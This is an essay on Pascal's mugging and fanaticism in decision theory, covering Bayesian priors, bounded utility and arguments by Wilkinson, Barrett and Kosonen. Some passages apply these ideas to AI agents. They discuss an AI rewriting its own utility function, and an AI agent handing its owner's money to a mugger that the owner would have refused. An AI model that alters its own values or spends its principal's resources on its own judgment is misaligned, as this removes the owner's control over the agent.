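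*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* gives a mathematical reason why credence should fall steeply as the stakes grow. An agent's credences about how many beings are at stake must add up to 1, but the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so credence in a stake of N must eventually fall faster than 1/N. But this argument only applies to hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "exactly N beings are at stake". Claims about what a magician can deliver overlap, since one who can deliver a million happy days can also deliver ten. Even for exclusive hypotheses, the total only limits the general trend. Credence can stay far above 1/N at a few numbers with short descriptions, as it does under a simplicity prior, and the mugger can pick one of those numbers.

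Robin Hanson's proposal would justify a proportional fall in probability, because only about one person in N can be in a position to decide the fate of N people. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that we would have to start out almost certain that humanity can do nothing about global warming, because a remedy would affect everyone born for centuries. The proposal also counts only people, so it gives the paperclip-making AI no reason to doubt a threat against paperclips.

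Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries a proportional fall and still gets into trouble. He puts the chance that the mugger can deliver x days of bliss at

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

which is about one in a billion for a single day. No promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. He also has to guess what the mugger will promise, and gives a promise of x days a chance of 1 in 2^x. The whole offer comes to a few billionths of a day.

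The mugger then says his Boss has arranged that whenever he promises x days, 2^x other muggers silently promise x days each. The 2^x muggers cancel the 1 in 2^x chance, so each possible promise adds as much as a millionth of a day to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible promises, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the Boss a credence of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite sum by 10^18 leaves it infinite. Pascal can make the sum finite again by having his credence fall exponentially with x. The mugger asks what reason Pascal has for the new function, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and adds that the Boss may have other powers he hasn't mentioned.

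The Boss succeeds because Pascal applied his function to one mugger's promise when the total on offer was x × 2^x days. If he had applied it to the total, the expected value would have stayed below a millionth of a day. So a function that lowers the probability in proportion to the days promised can withstand this attack, provided that the agent always applies it to the total on offer. Pascal still has no independent reason to adopt such a function, and a prior based on simplicity does not give him one.

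### Rewards for refusing

The formula c/p also assumes that Pascal has no chance of the reward if he refuses. If he has some chance, the formula becomes c/d, where d is the difference that paying makes to the probability of getting the reward. When d is zero, no stake is large enough to justify paying.

Hiller and Hasan use this in their own defence, which they call "many muggers" after the old objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. In their story, a stranger points out that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. Pascal had not considered this. The mugger had brought one remote possibility into his calculation and left out the ones that favour refusing. Once Pascal includes them all, they cancel, and his decision depends only on the 10 livres.

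This defence does not require Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. The mugger points out that one can divide any large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, each with a minute probability. Pascal should still step back, because doing so makes every one of these outcomes less likely and carries no matching dangers. Similarly, he should take into account the tiny chance that driving his car will worsen the climate, because it is greater than the chance that driving will improve it.

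The mugger protests that he has given his word, which nobody has done on behalf of the imagined benefactors. Hiller and Hasan reply, using Bayes's rule, that his request is evidence against his claimed powers, because a fraud is much more likely to want a wallet than a being who could grant quadrillions of happy days. This is a good reason to doubt him, but it lowers Pascal's credence by some fixed factor, and the mugger can raise the promised reward by the same factor. It also leaves open what a being who had the powers and asked for the wallet would do next. Such a being seems at least slightly more likely to reward payment if he has promised to.

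Hiller and Hasan allow that some of these possibilities may in fact be more likely than others. They claim only that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to give either side more weight. The larger the promise, the more closely the two sides have to match. If complying would lose Pascal one happy day and the mugger promises him 10^18, he should refuse as long as d is no more than 10^-18, which is 1 percent of his credence in the mugger. If the mugger promises 10^30, the two sides have to agree to within one part in 10^14.

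A person who cannot tell the two sides apart may be entitled to treat them as equal. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to an AI that computes its credences, because nothing in the computation makes the two sides equal. Its designers would have to add a rule that sets them equal when the evidence is too weak to separate them, and choose the threshold for "too weak".

A negative d does not make an agent safe either. If the agent concludes that strangers who claim magical powers tend to do the opposite of what they promise, it will keep its wallet when a mugger offers a reward for handing it over. But a mugger who knows how the agent thinks can offer the reward for keeping the wallet, and the agent will then hand it over.

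### Agents known never to pay

A mugger who wants five dollars gains nothing by threatening someone he knows will never pay, so a potential victim can gain by becoming known for refusing. If carrying out the threat takes any effort, the mugger also has a reason not to carry it out. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends committing in advance to ignore all blackmail and to accept only trades that benefit both sides.

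The agent has to keep to this policy after a threat arrives, when its calculation favours paying. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an AI might rewrite its own utility function so that giving in would no longer maximise it. A paperclip-making AI would then change how it values paperclips in order to protect them. The policy can deter only muggers who know about it and believe it, and it won't deter someone who wants to destroy paperclips anyway. With 10^30 paperclips at stake, even a small chance of meeting a mugger who isn't deterred weighs heavily in deciding whether the policy is worth adopting.

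Bostrom's mugger offers a reward. If Pascal refuses, he is no worse off than if they had never met, and by Pascal's own figures the deal benefits them both. If he followed a policy of refusing blackmail and accepting good trades, he would accept the offer.

Pascal could extend his policy of refusing threats to all such offers of reward. Frauds would then leave him alone, since they only want his wallet. But a genuine Operator of the Seventh Dimension would not give him the 10^18 happy days either. Refusing threats involves no such loss, because once muggers know that Pascal never gives in, even those who could carry out their threats have no motive to make them. Pascal values the chance of receiving the happy days at 100 happy days and his wallet at 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse rewards. Warning him that paying will attract imitators won't deter him,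 because as long as he gives each imitator the same credence, he expects to gain another 99 happy days from every new offer.

### Claims that cost nothing

Hiller and Hasan compare the mugger with a casino that runs the St. Petersburg game. The casino has to provide a coin and has shown their Pascal stacks of cash to prove it can pay, whereas the mugger provides nothing. The mugger can also leave his offer open permanently, and he suggests that Pascal could wire him 1,000 livres at any time in return for some fantastic number of happy days. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that he can repeat the offer until the victim has nothing left. When the promised days fail to arrive, Pascal should lower his credence, but the mugger can promise more or set a later date.

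If the mugger had to leave Pascal a deposit of 20 livres, to be forfeited if he failed to deliver, he would lose money by taking a wallet with 10 livres in it and breaking his promise. A participant in the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* compared the mugger with companies that freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them. Such a company can point to customers who trust it, some scientific support, and at least one life insurer willing to deal with it, whereas anyone can promise a hundred quadrillion units of utility.

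*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* calculates how little evidence such an easy promise should provide. If one stranger in a hundred would make such a request, hearing it can multiply your credence by at most 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of it, the limit would be a few billion. Both factors are small compared with the stakes a mugger can name. The post concludes that an agent whose credences are too high to resist the mugger should also give money to strangers who have asked for nothing, unless it is close to the borderline between paying and refusing. The mugger's speech helps determine who receives the money, but the agent is already prepared to give it to someone.

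### A mugger without magic

Kaczmarek argues that a mugger who keeps raising the stake must eventually claim something that contradicts his victim's basic understanding of the world, because there is a limit to what any individual can realistically do. On this view, an agent may ignore an outcome that is possible only under theories of the world that it hardly believes.

The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2020) tells a story that involves no magic. He approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. He says a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity within two years. He adds that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time.

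Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that his £2 will make the difference. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion. According to published research the mugger has brought, the Earth could stay habitable for about a billion years and ten quadrillion people could still live on it. Pascal's pint is therefore worth ten lives in expectation. He objects that there is a 99 percent chance humanity will die out early from some other cause. The pint is still worth a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 (Balfour's mugger mistakenly says 200), so Pascal buys it.

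This story is easier to believe than one about the Seventh Dimension, and Kaczmarek's rule would not exclude it, because deadly diseases and unpaid electricity bills fit everything we know about the world. But the mugger can no longer raise the stake at will, since the ten quadrillion comes from estimates that Pascal can check. If Pascal had given the brewery's story a probability of one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the pint would have been worth about three minutes of one person's life, and he could reasonably have kept his £2. The result depends heavily on Pascal's credences, and one in a billion seems too high for a stranger's tale of a secret plot to exterminate humanity.

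Balfour's mugger then tells Pascal that "the future of humanity itself" will mug him for the rest of his life, because every act has some chance of contributing to humanity's extinction. If Pascal drives to the shop near an important diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with a story in favour of that shop. Its packaging is a calming blue, but the other shop's is a fierce orange, which might lead a future leader who shops there to make a rash decision. He proposes to treat the two risks as equal and choose the shop he prefers. The mugger answers that having a story for each side does not make the stories equally likely, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide the choice.

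Hiller and Hasan say that their defence applies to such risks only when they are symmetrical, and that at least some are. The envoy and the orange packaging are good candidates, because Pascal has no evidence about which is the greater danger. A laboratory known to be working on a deadly virus would not be, because he would have evidence of the danger. If Pascal nevertheless tries to compare the two shops, he will waste a great deal of time, but nobody is robbing him. A shopkeeper who wanted his business could take advantage of him by mentioning the envoy and leaving out the packaging.

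## Whether paying the mugger is an error

Most people who hear about Bostrom's Pascal conclude that something is wrong with a rule that tells him to pay. Some philosophers think instead that the rule is right and our reaction to it is mistaken. The dispute is easier to judge in a case without a mugger, where nobody has to wonder whether a stranger is lying. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes one called Long-Shot Utopia. You can give a large sum to an anti-malaria charity, which will certainly save 1,000 lives. Or you can give it to research on a mythical substance, which has one chance in 10^18 of producing 10^27 happy lives and will otherwise achieve nothing. If every life counts equally, the expected numbers of lives are

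- charity: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000
- research: 10^-18 × 10^27 = 1,000,000,000

By this measure the research is a million times better, although choosing it almost certainly means a thousand people die and nothing is gained. Barrett thinks only extremely strong arguments could make anyone accept this.

Wilkinson, who accepts such verdicts, doubts that we should put much trust in intuition when probabilities are small. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that vast payoffs are hard to comprehend. In real life, anyone offered such stakes would also have good reason to suspect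 a trick or a hallucination, and that suspicion may affect how we judge the imaginary case.

These findings show that people cannot tell small probabilities apart by feel, but they do not show that people would be right to choose the research. Barrett replies that the conviction against fanaticism grows firmer the more people reflect on it. To make progress, defenders of fanaticism need an argument from premises their opponents already accept.

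### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, you are dying and there is no afterlife, but God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then arrives with other tickets to trade.

1. Your ticket is certain to give you 1 year.
2. The devil offers a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. You would live ten times as long in return for a 1 in 1,000 risk, so you trade.
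3. He offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. This seems just as good a deal, so you trade again.
4. He goes on multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, and each new ticket seems better than the one you hold.
5. By transitivity, if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.
6. After 50,000 trades, you have given up a certain year of life for a ticket that almost certainly won't work, and you die that night.

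| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 1 in 2 |
| 2,301 | 10^2,301 | 1 in 10 |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | 1 in a million |
| 36,823 | 10^36,823 | 1 in 10^16 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

After 36,823 trades, the ticket's chance of working is as low as the chance Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger of paying. The argument needs only transitivity and a willingness to make each trade, without multiplying any probability by a value, so it also applies to people who reject expected utility.

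Wilkinson's assumption about the trades, called Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some fixed ratio below 1, such as 0.999, such that you can always multiply the probability by it and make up for the loss with a large enough prize. Repeating these trades eventually brings the probability below any level above zero. The ratio has to be fixed because if the acceptable cuts kept shrinking, the probability might never fall below, say, 1 in 1,000.

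Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either give up transitivity or refuse one of the trades, however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call the second option timidity, and use an example to show how odd it is. A machine has a 10 percent chance of being triggered, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. Suppose a timid person would not let the chance of success fall to 9.9 percent for any number of lives. An engineer now modifies the machine so that when triggered it saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100, and 999 lives the other time. This looks like a clear improvement. The engineer repeats the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody, which is the deal the timid person refused. So at some stage this person must reject a change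 that would usually save ten times as many lives, because of a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who would not give up 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of any prize. If you would give up one life for such a chance, your choice changes when someone multiplies all the stakes by 1,000, even though you count every life equally. If you would not give up even the smallest certain good for it, there must be two probabilities between one in a quadrillion and certainty, as close together as you like, such that a tiny good at the higher probability is at least as good as any prize at the lower one.

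### Adding ancient Egypt

Wilkinson concedes that some people will not mind rejecting Minimal Trade-Offs, and so relies more on an argument that starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that most decision theories satisfy. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The principle does not rank the two options in Long-Shot Utopia, because the charity has the better chance of producing 1,000 lives and the research has the better chance of producing a million.

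It can settle the choice once we count value that exists whatever we choose. Barrett illustrates this with five equally likely states of the world, using a 1 in 5 chance instead of a tiny one to keep the table small. The numbers in the table are counts of happy lives.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
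| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble + background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the background included, the gamble yields 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 lives, and the sure thing yields 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The gamble now stochastically dominates the sure thing, even though the choice doesn't affect the background.

In this table, the background is worth nothing exactly when the gamble pays off. In Wilkinson's argument, the background is instead the value of whatever happened in ancient Egypt, which has no connection with how the gamble turns out. If you are uncertain enough about that value, the gamble plus that value dominates the sure thing plus that value. Someone who rejects fanaticism may therefore have to take the gamble because they are uncertain about ancient Egypt.

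Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is instead about the value of what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which research could settle. Once you knew that value, you would add the same number to every outcome. This should not change how you ranked the options before considering the Indus Valley, so you would no longer think the gamble better than the sure thing. You must therefore prefer the gamble today, knowing that you would change your mind whatever archaeologists found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

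Besides stochastic dominance, the argument assumes that value adds up across all of history without limit, that adding a known amount to every outcome leaves a ranking unchanged, and that it is irrational to hold a preference you know you would reverse whatever you learned. It also requires a great deal of uncertainty. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose width is at least the sure gain divided by the probability of the prize. For Long-Shot Utopia that is 1,000 / 10^-18, or 10^21 lives. You would have to think it as likely as not that your best guess was wrong by more than that. Nobody is that unsure about ancient Egypt, since only about 10^11 people have ever lived, but the rest of the universe is a better candidate. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that we are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets for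 the argument to apply to gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance, and probably to much longer odds.

### Matching troubles for the fanatic

Barrett uses the term "moderates" for people who reject fanaticism, and answers the devil by comparing the devil's trades to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but if you keep removing grains, no heap is left. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails, but they agree that it does. Similarly, a cut of 0.1 percent never seems to make a probability negligible, but 50,000 such cuts do. On this view, one of the trades is bad, but the boundary is too vague for anyone to say which.

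This explains why every trade looks attractive, and Barrett does not think accepting some vagueness does much harm. The explanation is less helpful to someone programming an AI, because the program has to accept or refuse each ticket. The programmer must either pick a cut-off that will look arbitrary or find a way to make the program's choices vague as well.

Against the argument from Egypt, Barrett relies on a result from Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. The idea that unaffected events should not change a ranking is called separability. If value has no upper limit, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance for fanatics and moderates alike. To see how, take two games called Leftie and Rightie. A pointer lands left or right with equal chance. If it lands left, Leftie pays 2 lives. If it lands right, a coin is tossed until it comes up heads, and Leftie pays 4 lives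 for heads on the first toss, 8 on the second, 16 on the third, and so on. Rightie uses the same pointer and coin but swaps left and right. The two games offer the same prizes with the same chances, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good. Now add Leftie to each of them:

| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftie + Leftie | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Rightie + Leftie | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

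Adding the same thing to two equally good games has made one of them better by two lives at every level. A fanatic could reply that separability should hold only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, where fanatics can satisfy it and moderates who accept stochastic dominance cannot. Barrett objects that our reason for ignoring ancient Egypt has nothing to do with how many outcomes a gamble has. The restricted principle would also be of little use in practice, because it stops applying once you give any credence to the idea that some ancient Egyptian played a game with infinitely many possible prizes.

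Fanatics also have a problem with the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss. Beckstead and Thomas show that they must value a game of this kind above anything it could pay, even if they reject expected utility. For any prize x0, fanaticism implies that there is a prize x1 so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for certain. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some prize x2 is better than x1 for certain, a 1/8 chance of some x3 is better than x2 for certain, and so on. Suppose a game pays x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4, x3 with probability 1/8, and so on. This game is better than x1 because it includes a 1/4 chance of x2, and better than x2 because it includes a 1/8 chance of x3. The same reasoning applies to every prize on the list.

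This leads fanatics into the inconsistency that Wilkinson finds in moderates. Suppose a fanatic can choose between the ordinary St. Petersburg game and a second one, played with a separate coin, that always pays one extra life. The second game is better. But if it is played and pays 9 lives, say, the fanatic would rather have the first game, still unplayed. The fanatic therefore prefers the second game while knowing that any result will reverse that preference. Kosonen concludes that Wilkinson's argument cannot be sound, because two of its premises, stochastic dominance and the ban on foreseeable reversals, together imply that fanaticism is false. Everyone has to reject at least one of the premises, so the argument is no reason to become a fanatic.

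Fanaticism also revives Pascal's wager. If some tiny chance of a huge finite reward is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better still. Barrett thinks fanatics would have to spend their lives looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite goods. This seems worse than a vague boundary, though Beckstead and Thomas find both fanaticism and timidity hard to accept and do not choose between them.

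### Pascal's Hell

A fanatic might still say that maximising expected utility does best in the long run. Kosonen tests this in a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to toss a coin for Pascal. If it lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will make the same offer again. He can make the offer up to 20 million times before the Sun ends life on Earth in a billion years.

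The coin is biased. Satan first says that if Pascal and his descendants accept every offer, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex, and that he will create 1,000 googolplex happy planets if heads comes up. He then realises he has read from the wrong page of his manual. The chance is really one in Graham's number, which is vastly larger than Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3, but the prize is a million times Graham's number of planets. The correction delights Pascal because it raises the expected number of happy planets from 1,000 to 1,000,000. He accepts, the coin lands tails, and Satan promises to return in fifty years.

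Pascal is overwhelmingly likely to suffer a billion years of torture if he accepts every offer, and he avoids all of it if he refuses the first, so the long-run argument supports refusing in this case. Kosonen concludes that only another argument, such as one from the axioms, could show that one should always maximise expected utility.

A run of about 0.7 × N attempts gives an even chance of winning at least once at odds of 1 in N. At the odds Pascal gives the mugger in Bostrom's story, that would take everyone alive, accepting one offer a day, roughly 2,400 years. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people live only once and not for long, so they have no reason to choose as if they could play indefinitely. Wilkinson thinks this may be right for choices about one's own life, but not for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless agents. If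 they all maximise expected value, even fanatical choices will sometimes succeed.

In Kosonen's example, Satan makes his offer on other planets too, and all their inhabitants accept, yet the universe still almost certainly contains no joy. A group of agents can rescue the long-run argument only if it is large enough for the odds. If each gamble has a one-in-n chance of success, the group needs roughly n agents. Wilkinson suggests that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough if their gambles were independent of each other. But promises by the same mugger, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. Pascal's credence that the man has magical powers is one in 10^15, so however many deals Pascal makes with him, the chance of ever being paid cannot rise above that.

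### Whether the fanatic is being exploited

A fanatic can deny that the mugger exploits his victim, though "exploits" is a natural word for it. Bostrom's Pascal is not caught in a money pump, because he might win. If he loses, he can regret the result without regretting the decision. In Kosonen's dialogue, Pascal takes this view after the coin lands tails: "I made the right choice, given the information I had."

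If a million agents like Bostrom's Pascal each hand over 10 livres, the muggers collect 10 million livres, and the chance that even one agent ever gets the promised reward is at most about one in ten billion. A lying mugger knows that he will profit. Most frauds work because the victim believes something false, so a warning can stop them. But Pascal already thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so a warning would save his money only if it made him think the promise so unlikely to be kept that the reward no longer justified paying.

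The fanatic's defence also fails for games whose prizes have no upper limit, because there the loss can be certain. Barrett, following Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, imagines a fanatic who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. The fanatic pays a little to swap it for a ticket to a second game in which every prize is a dollar higher. The second game is played and pays, say, $9. The fanatic would now give up the $9 and pay any amount, perhaps $1 million, to get the original ticket back. The fanatic then holds the same ticket as before but is more than $1 million poorer, and something similar would have happened whatever the second game paid. Looking ahead does not prevent the loss. In Kosonen's version, an agent that foresees a $100 swap of this kind pays $50 to avoid being offered it, though it could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

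Barrett considers this worse than the money pumps that threaten moderates, because there is no limit to what the fanatic will pay. A mugger could even try it without running any games. He could promise the fanatic a St. Petersburg prize, exchange it for the slightly better promise for free, announce a result, and then charge for changing back. If the fanatic's credence in the mugger's powers stayed above zero throughout, and nothing else on offer had infinite expected value, the fanatic would pay whatever the mugger asked and end up with the original promise.

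In the ordinary mugging, where the stake is finite and the loss is only almost certain, whether paying is an error depends on whose standards we apply. Suppose an AI agent pays the mugger with its owner's money. An owner who shares the agent's credences and unbounded utility would have paid too, and has no complaint about the decision. But an owner who would have refused has lost money to a stranger, and the agent's belief that it was a good bet doesn't make up for that.

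## A ceiling on utility and what it leaves exposed

An owner who does not want an AI agent to give money to muggers can build it with a ceiling on its utility, a fixed number that no outcome's utility can exceed. A mugger can still promise any number of lives or happy days, but his promise can add no more utility than the gap between the agent's current utility and the ceiling. If the agent's credence in the promise is low enough, the expected gain is smaller than the utility of keeping the money in its wallet. A matching floor limits how much utility he can threaten to take away. De Blanc suggested the same change as a way around his theorems.

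The limit can apply to value itself or only to the utilities an agent uses in its decisions. Barrett finds a limit on value implausible in ethics, because it would be arbitrary to treat one more happy life as worth less than the last. It is even harder to believe that one more life of suffering is less bad than the one before. A limit only on utility allows every life to be equally valuable, but gives additional lives less and less weight when the agent chooses between gambles.

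Decision theorists had a reason to accept a ceiling on utility before anyone worried about Pascal's Mugging. Kosonen explains that the standard axioms imply one when they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Without a ceiling, a version of the St. Petersburg game could offer prizes that each have at least twice the utility of the one before. Its expected utility would be infinite, so it would violate the Continuity axiom in the same way as an infinitely good salvation. The agent's protection depends on how high the ceiling is, which the axioms don't determine.

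### How low the ceiling must be

Suppose an AI agent's utility for a world with n happy lives is

U(n) = 1 − exp(−n/N)

where N is a number the designer chooses. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. While n is small, each life adds about 1/N. At n = N the agent has 63 percent of all the utility it could ever have, and at n = 5N it has more than 99 percent.

A mugger asks this agent for $5, which is worth 0.001 lives if $5,000 would save one. The agent starts near n = 0, and its credence that he will keep his promise is 10^-15. Since utility never exceeds 1, no promise can add more than 10^-15 to the expected utility of paying.

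| N | Utility lost by paying | Most a promise can add | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^-13 | 10^-15 | Refuse |
| 10^12 | 10^-15 | 10^-15 | Borderline |
| 10^13 | 10^-16 | 10^-15 | Pay, if he promises enough |

When N is 10^13, a promise of just over a trillion lives is enough. The borderline value of N is c/p, the number of lives given up divided by the credence. A mugger calculates the same ratio when he sets his offer.

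An agent that refuses to pay $5 will still pay a smaller amount. The most it will pay for any promise is worth about p × N lives, which is 10^-5 lives, or five cents, when N is 10^10. Kosonen notes that an agent with bounded utility always has some such price and might lose everything if the mugger keeps coming back. At four cents a visit, he would need 125 visits to collect his $5, provided that the agent's credence did not fall in the meantime. The ceiling stops him from profiting by making ever larger promises, but he could still profit by telling a more believable story. If he raised the agent's credence to one in a trillion, he could ask for almost $50 at once.

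The same formula lets the agent take real dangers seriously. It would sacrifice up to 10,000 lives to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a sufficiently large disaster. Its everyday choices also look normal, because it values saving 2,000 lives twice as much as saving 1,000, to within one part in twenty million.

### Good bets that the agent refuses

Barrett tests the ceiling with Likely Utopia, a variant of Long-Shot Utopia in which the charity still saves 1,000 lives for certain but the research has a 0.9 chance of producing its 10^27 lives. Barrett argues that an agent close enough to its ceiling would choose the charity, even though funding the research now seems clearly better.

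Suppose, for simplicity, that utility rises in a straight line with the number of lives saved until it reaches the ceiling, and that the world is 1,000 lives short of that point. The charity is certain to close the gap, and the research has a 0.9 probability of closing it. Any further lives the research would save add no utility, so the charity has the higher expected gain, equivalent to 1,000 lives rather than 900.

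A smooth curve can avoid this problem. In the exponential formula, n lives that are certain to exist anyway multiply the utility of every gain and loss by the same factor, exp(−n/N), so they cannot change the agent's choice, however close they bring its utility to the ceiling. The agent chooses the charity only if the charity's 1,000 lives would close more than nine-tenths of the remaining gap to the ceiling. When N is 10^10, they would close about a ten-millionth of it, so the agent funds the research.

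But the formula gives the same kind of answer when the numbers are larger. The agent would rather save 24 billion lives for certain than take a 0.9 chance of saving any number, however large. If it could save 140 billion for certain, it would turn down even a 999,999-in-a-million chance of saving more.

Kosonen describes a worse case from Beckstead and Thomas. One option produces many happy lives if a coin lands heads and gives one person a headache if it lands tails. A second option produces far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. Suppose N is 10^10, the first option offers 400 billion lives, and the agent counts a headache as equal to losing a millionth of a life. The second headache then lowers utility by 10^-16, while any number of further lives raises it by at most 4 × 10^-18, so the agent rejects the second option. If utility also has a floor, a chance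 of giving someone one more lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of any number of additional lives of misery.

### Alice and the strangers

Kosonen also shows that an agent that adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a bounded function to the total can favour a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. This violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

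To put numbers on Kosonen's example, let the agent's utility be 1 − exp(−w/10), where w is total well-being. Alice can have a well-being of 10 for certain, or toss a coin for 30 on heads and 5 on tails. Suppose she is as cautious about her own well-being as the agent is about the total. If nobody else exists, she and the agent both prefer the toss.

Ten strangers now join the example. Each has a well-being of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Nothing Alice does affects them.

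| | Utility the toss adds on heads | Utility the toss removes on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Alice and ten strangers | 0.000014 | 0.239 |

On heads, the strangers have already brought the total close to the ceiling, so Alice's gain hardly counts, but on tails her loss counts in full. The agent therefore chooses the sure thing for her, which gives her worse prospects without benefiting the strangers.

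Kosonen proves that a rule with both a ceiling and a floor must produce conflicts of this kind, whatever attitude individuals take to risk. Rules that ignore small probabilities violate the same principle, so the principle gives no reason to prefer them to a ceiling. A designer could make the conflicts rarer by raising the ceiling far above ordinary totals, but then the mugger could offer more utility.

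### Muggings aimed at bounded agents

Lowering the ceiling can expose an agent to a different attack. Barrett imagines someone who is almost certain that the world contains 10^10 lives, but gives a probability of 10^-18 to its containing nobody else. One option, Big if Big, adds 10^60 lives if the world is big. The other, Small if Small, adds a single life if the world is small. When N is 10^8, their expected utilities are

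- Big if Big: about exp(−100) = 4 × 10^-44
- Small if Small: about 10^-18 × 10^-8 = 10^-26

The agent chooses a minute chance of adding one life over Big if Big, which is nearly certain to add 10^60. Barrett calls this choice "worse than fanatical", since a fanatic accepts such a small chance only for a vast prize. The agent chooses this way only if the world holds many times N lives. When N is 10^10, Big if Big is worth 0.37, and the agent chooses it instead.

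A mugger can exploit this by persuading the agent to consider an almost empty world. He says that everyone else is a simulation with no feelings, and that he will create one real person if the agent does as he asks. If N is 10^8 and the agent gives his story a credence of 10^-18, it would sacrifice about four billion of the ten billion people who almost certainly do exist for the chance of creating that one person.

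If the stranger tells the agent that the world is empty, the weight of his promise increases by a factor of about exp(n/N), where n is the number of lives the agent otherwise believes in. When n and N are both ten billion, that factor is only 2.7. But an agent that cares about lives everywhere has to estimate how many there are on other planets, and how easily the stranger can exploit it depends on that estimate. If it thinks the universe holds 10^12 lives, the factor is about 3 × 10^43.

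A threat can work on an agent that would refuse any promised reward, because an agent near its utility ceiling has little to gain and much to lose. Suppose N is 10^10 and the agent knows of 10^11 lives. If its credence in the mugger's claim is 10^-15, it would refuse to hand over $5 for any reward. But if the mugger threatens to kill everyone, the expected loss of utility is about 10^-15, while giving up $5 lowers the agent's utility by only about 5 × 10^-18, so it pays. The same formula also fails to limit threats of misery. If n stands for happy lives minus miserable ones, U(n) falls without limit as n becomes more negative, so the formula needs a separate floor.

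Finally, a mugger does not have to know where the ceiling is. He can offer to take the agent halfway to the best outcome it could conceive of. If N is 10^13, the agent starts near zero and its credence in the offer is 10^-15, the offer is worth 5 × 10^-16, five times what the agent loses by handing over $5. The mugger mentions no enormous number, so a rule that lowers the agent's credence in proportion to the number of lives mentioned might not protect it. LessWrong users have discussed muggings of bounded agents since at least December 2012, when Benya posted *Pascal's Mugging for bounded utility functions*.

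### Whose utility has the ceiling

For a person who obeys the axioms, a utility function only describes their preferences, so they don't choose it. If you would not give up $5 for a 10^-15 chance of anything at all, then no outcome can be more than 10^15 times as good for you as keeping the $5. Your refusal shows that your utility has a ceiling and roughly where it lies.

The designer of an AI has to decide whether to bound its utility function. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant said that anyone building an agent from scratch can give it a bounded function, which "essentially prevents Pascal's Mugging". Another replied that the bounds would be arbitrary, and that the mugging would still work if they were wide enough. The values of N in the first table support both participants.

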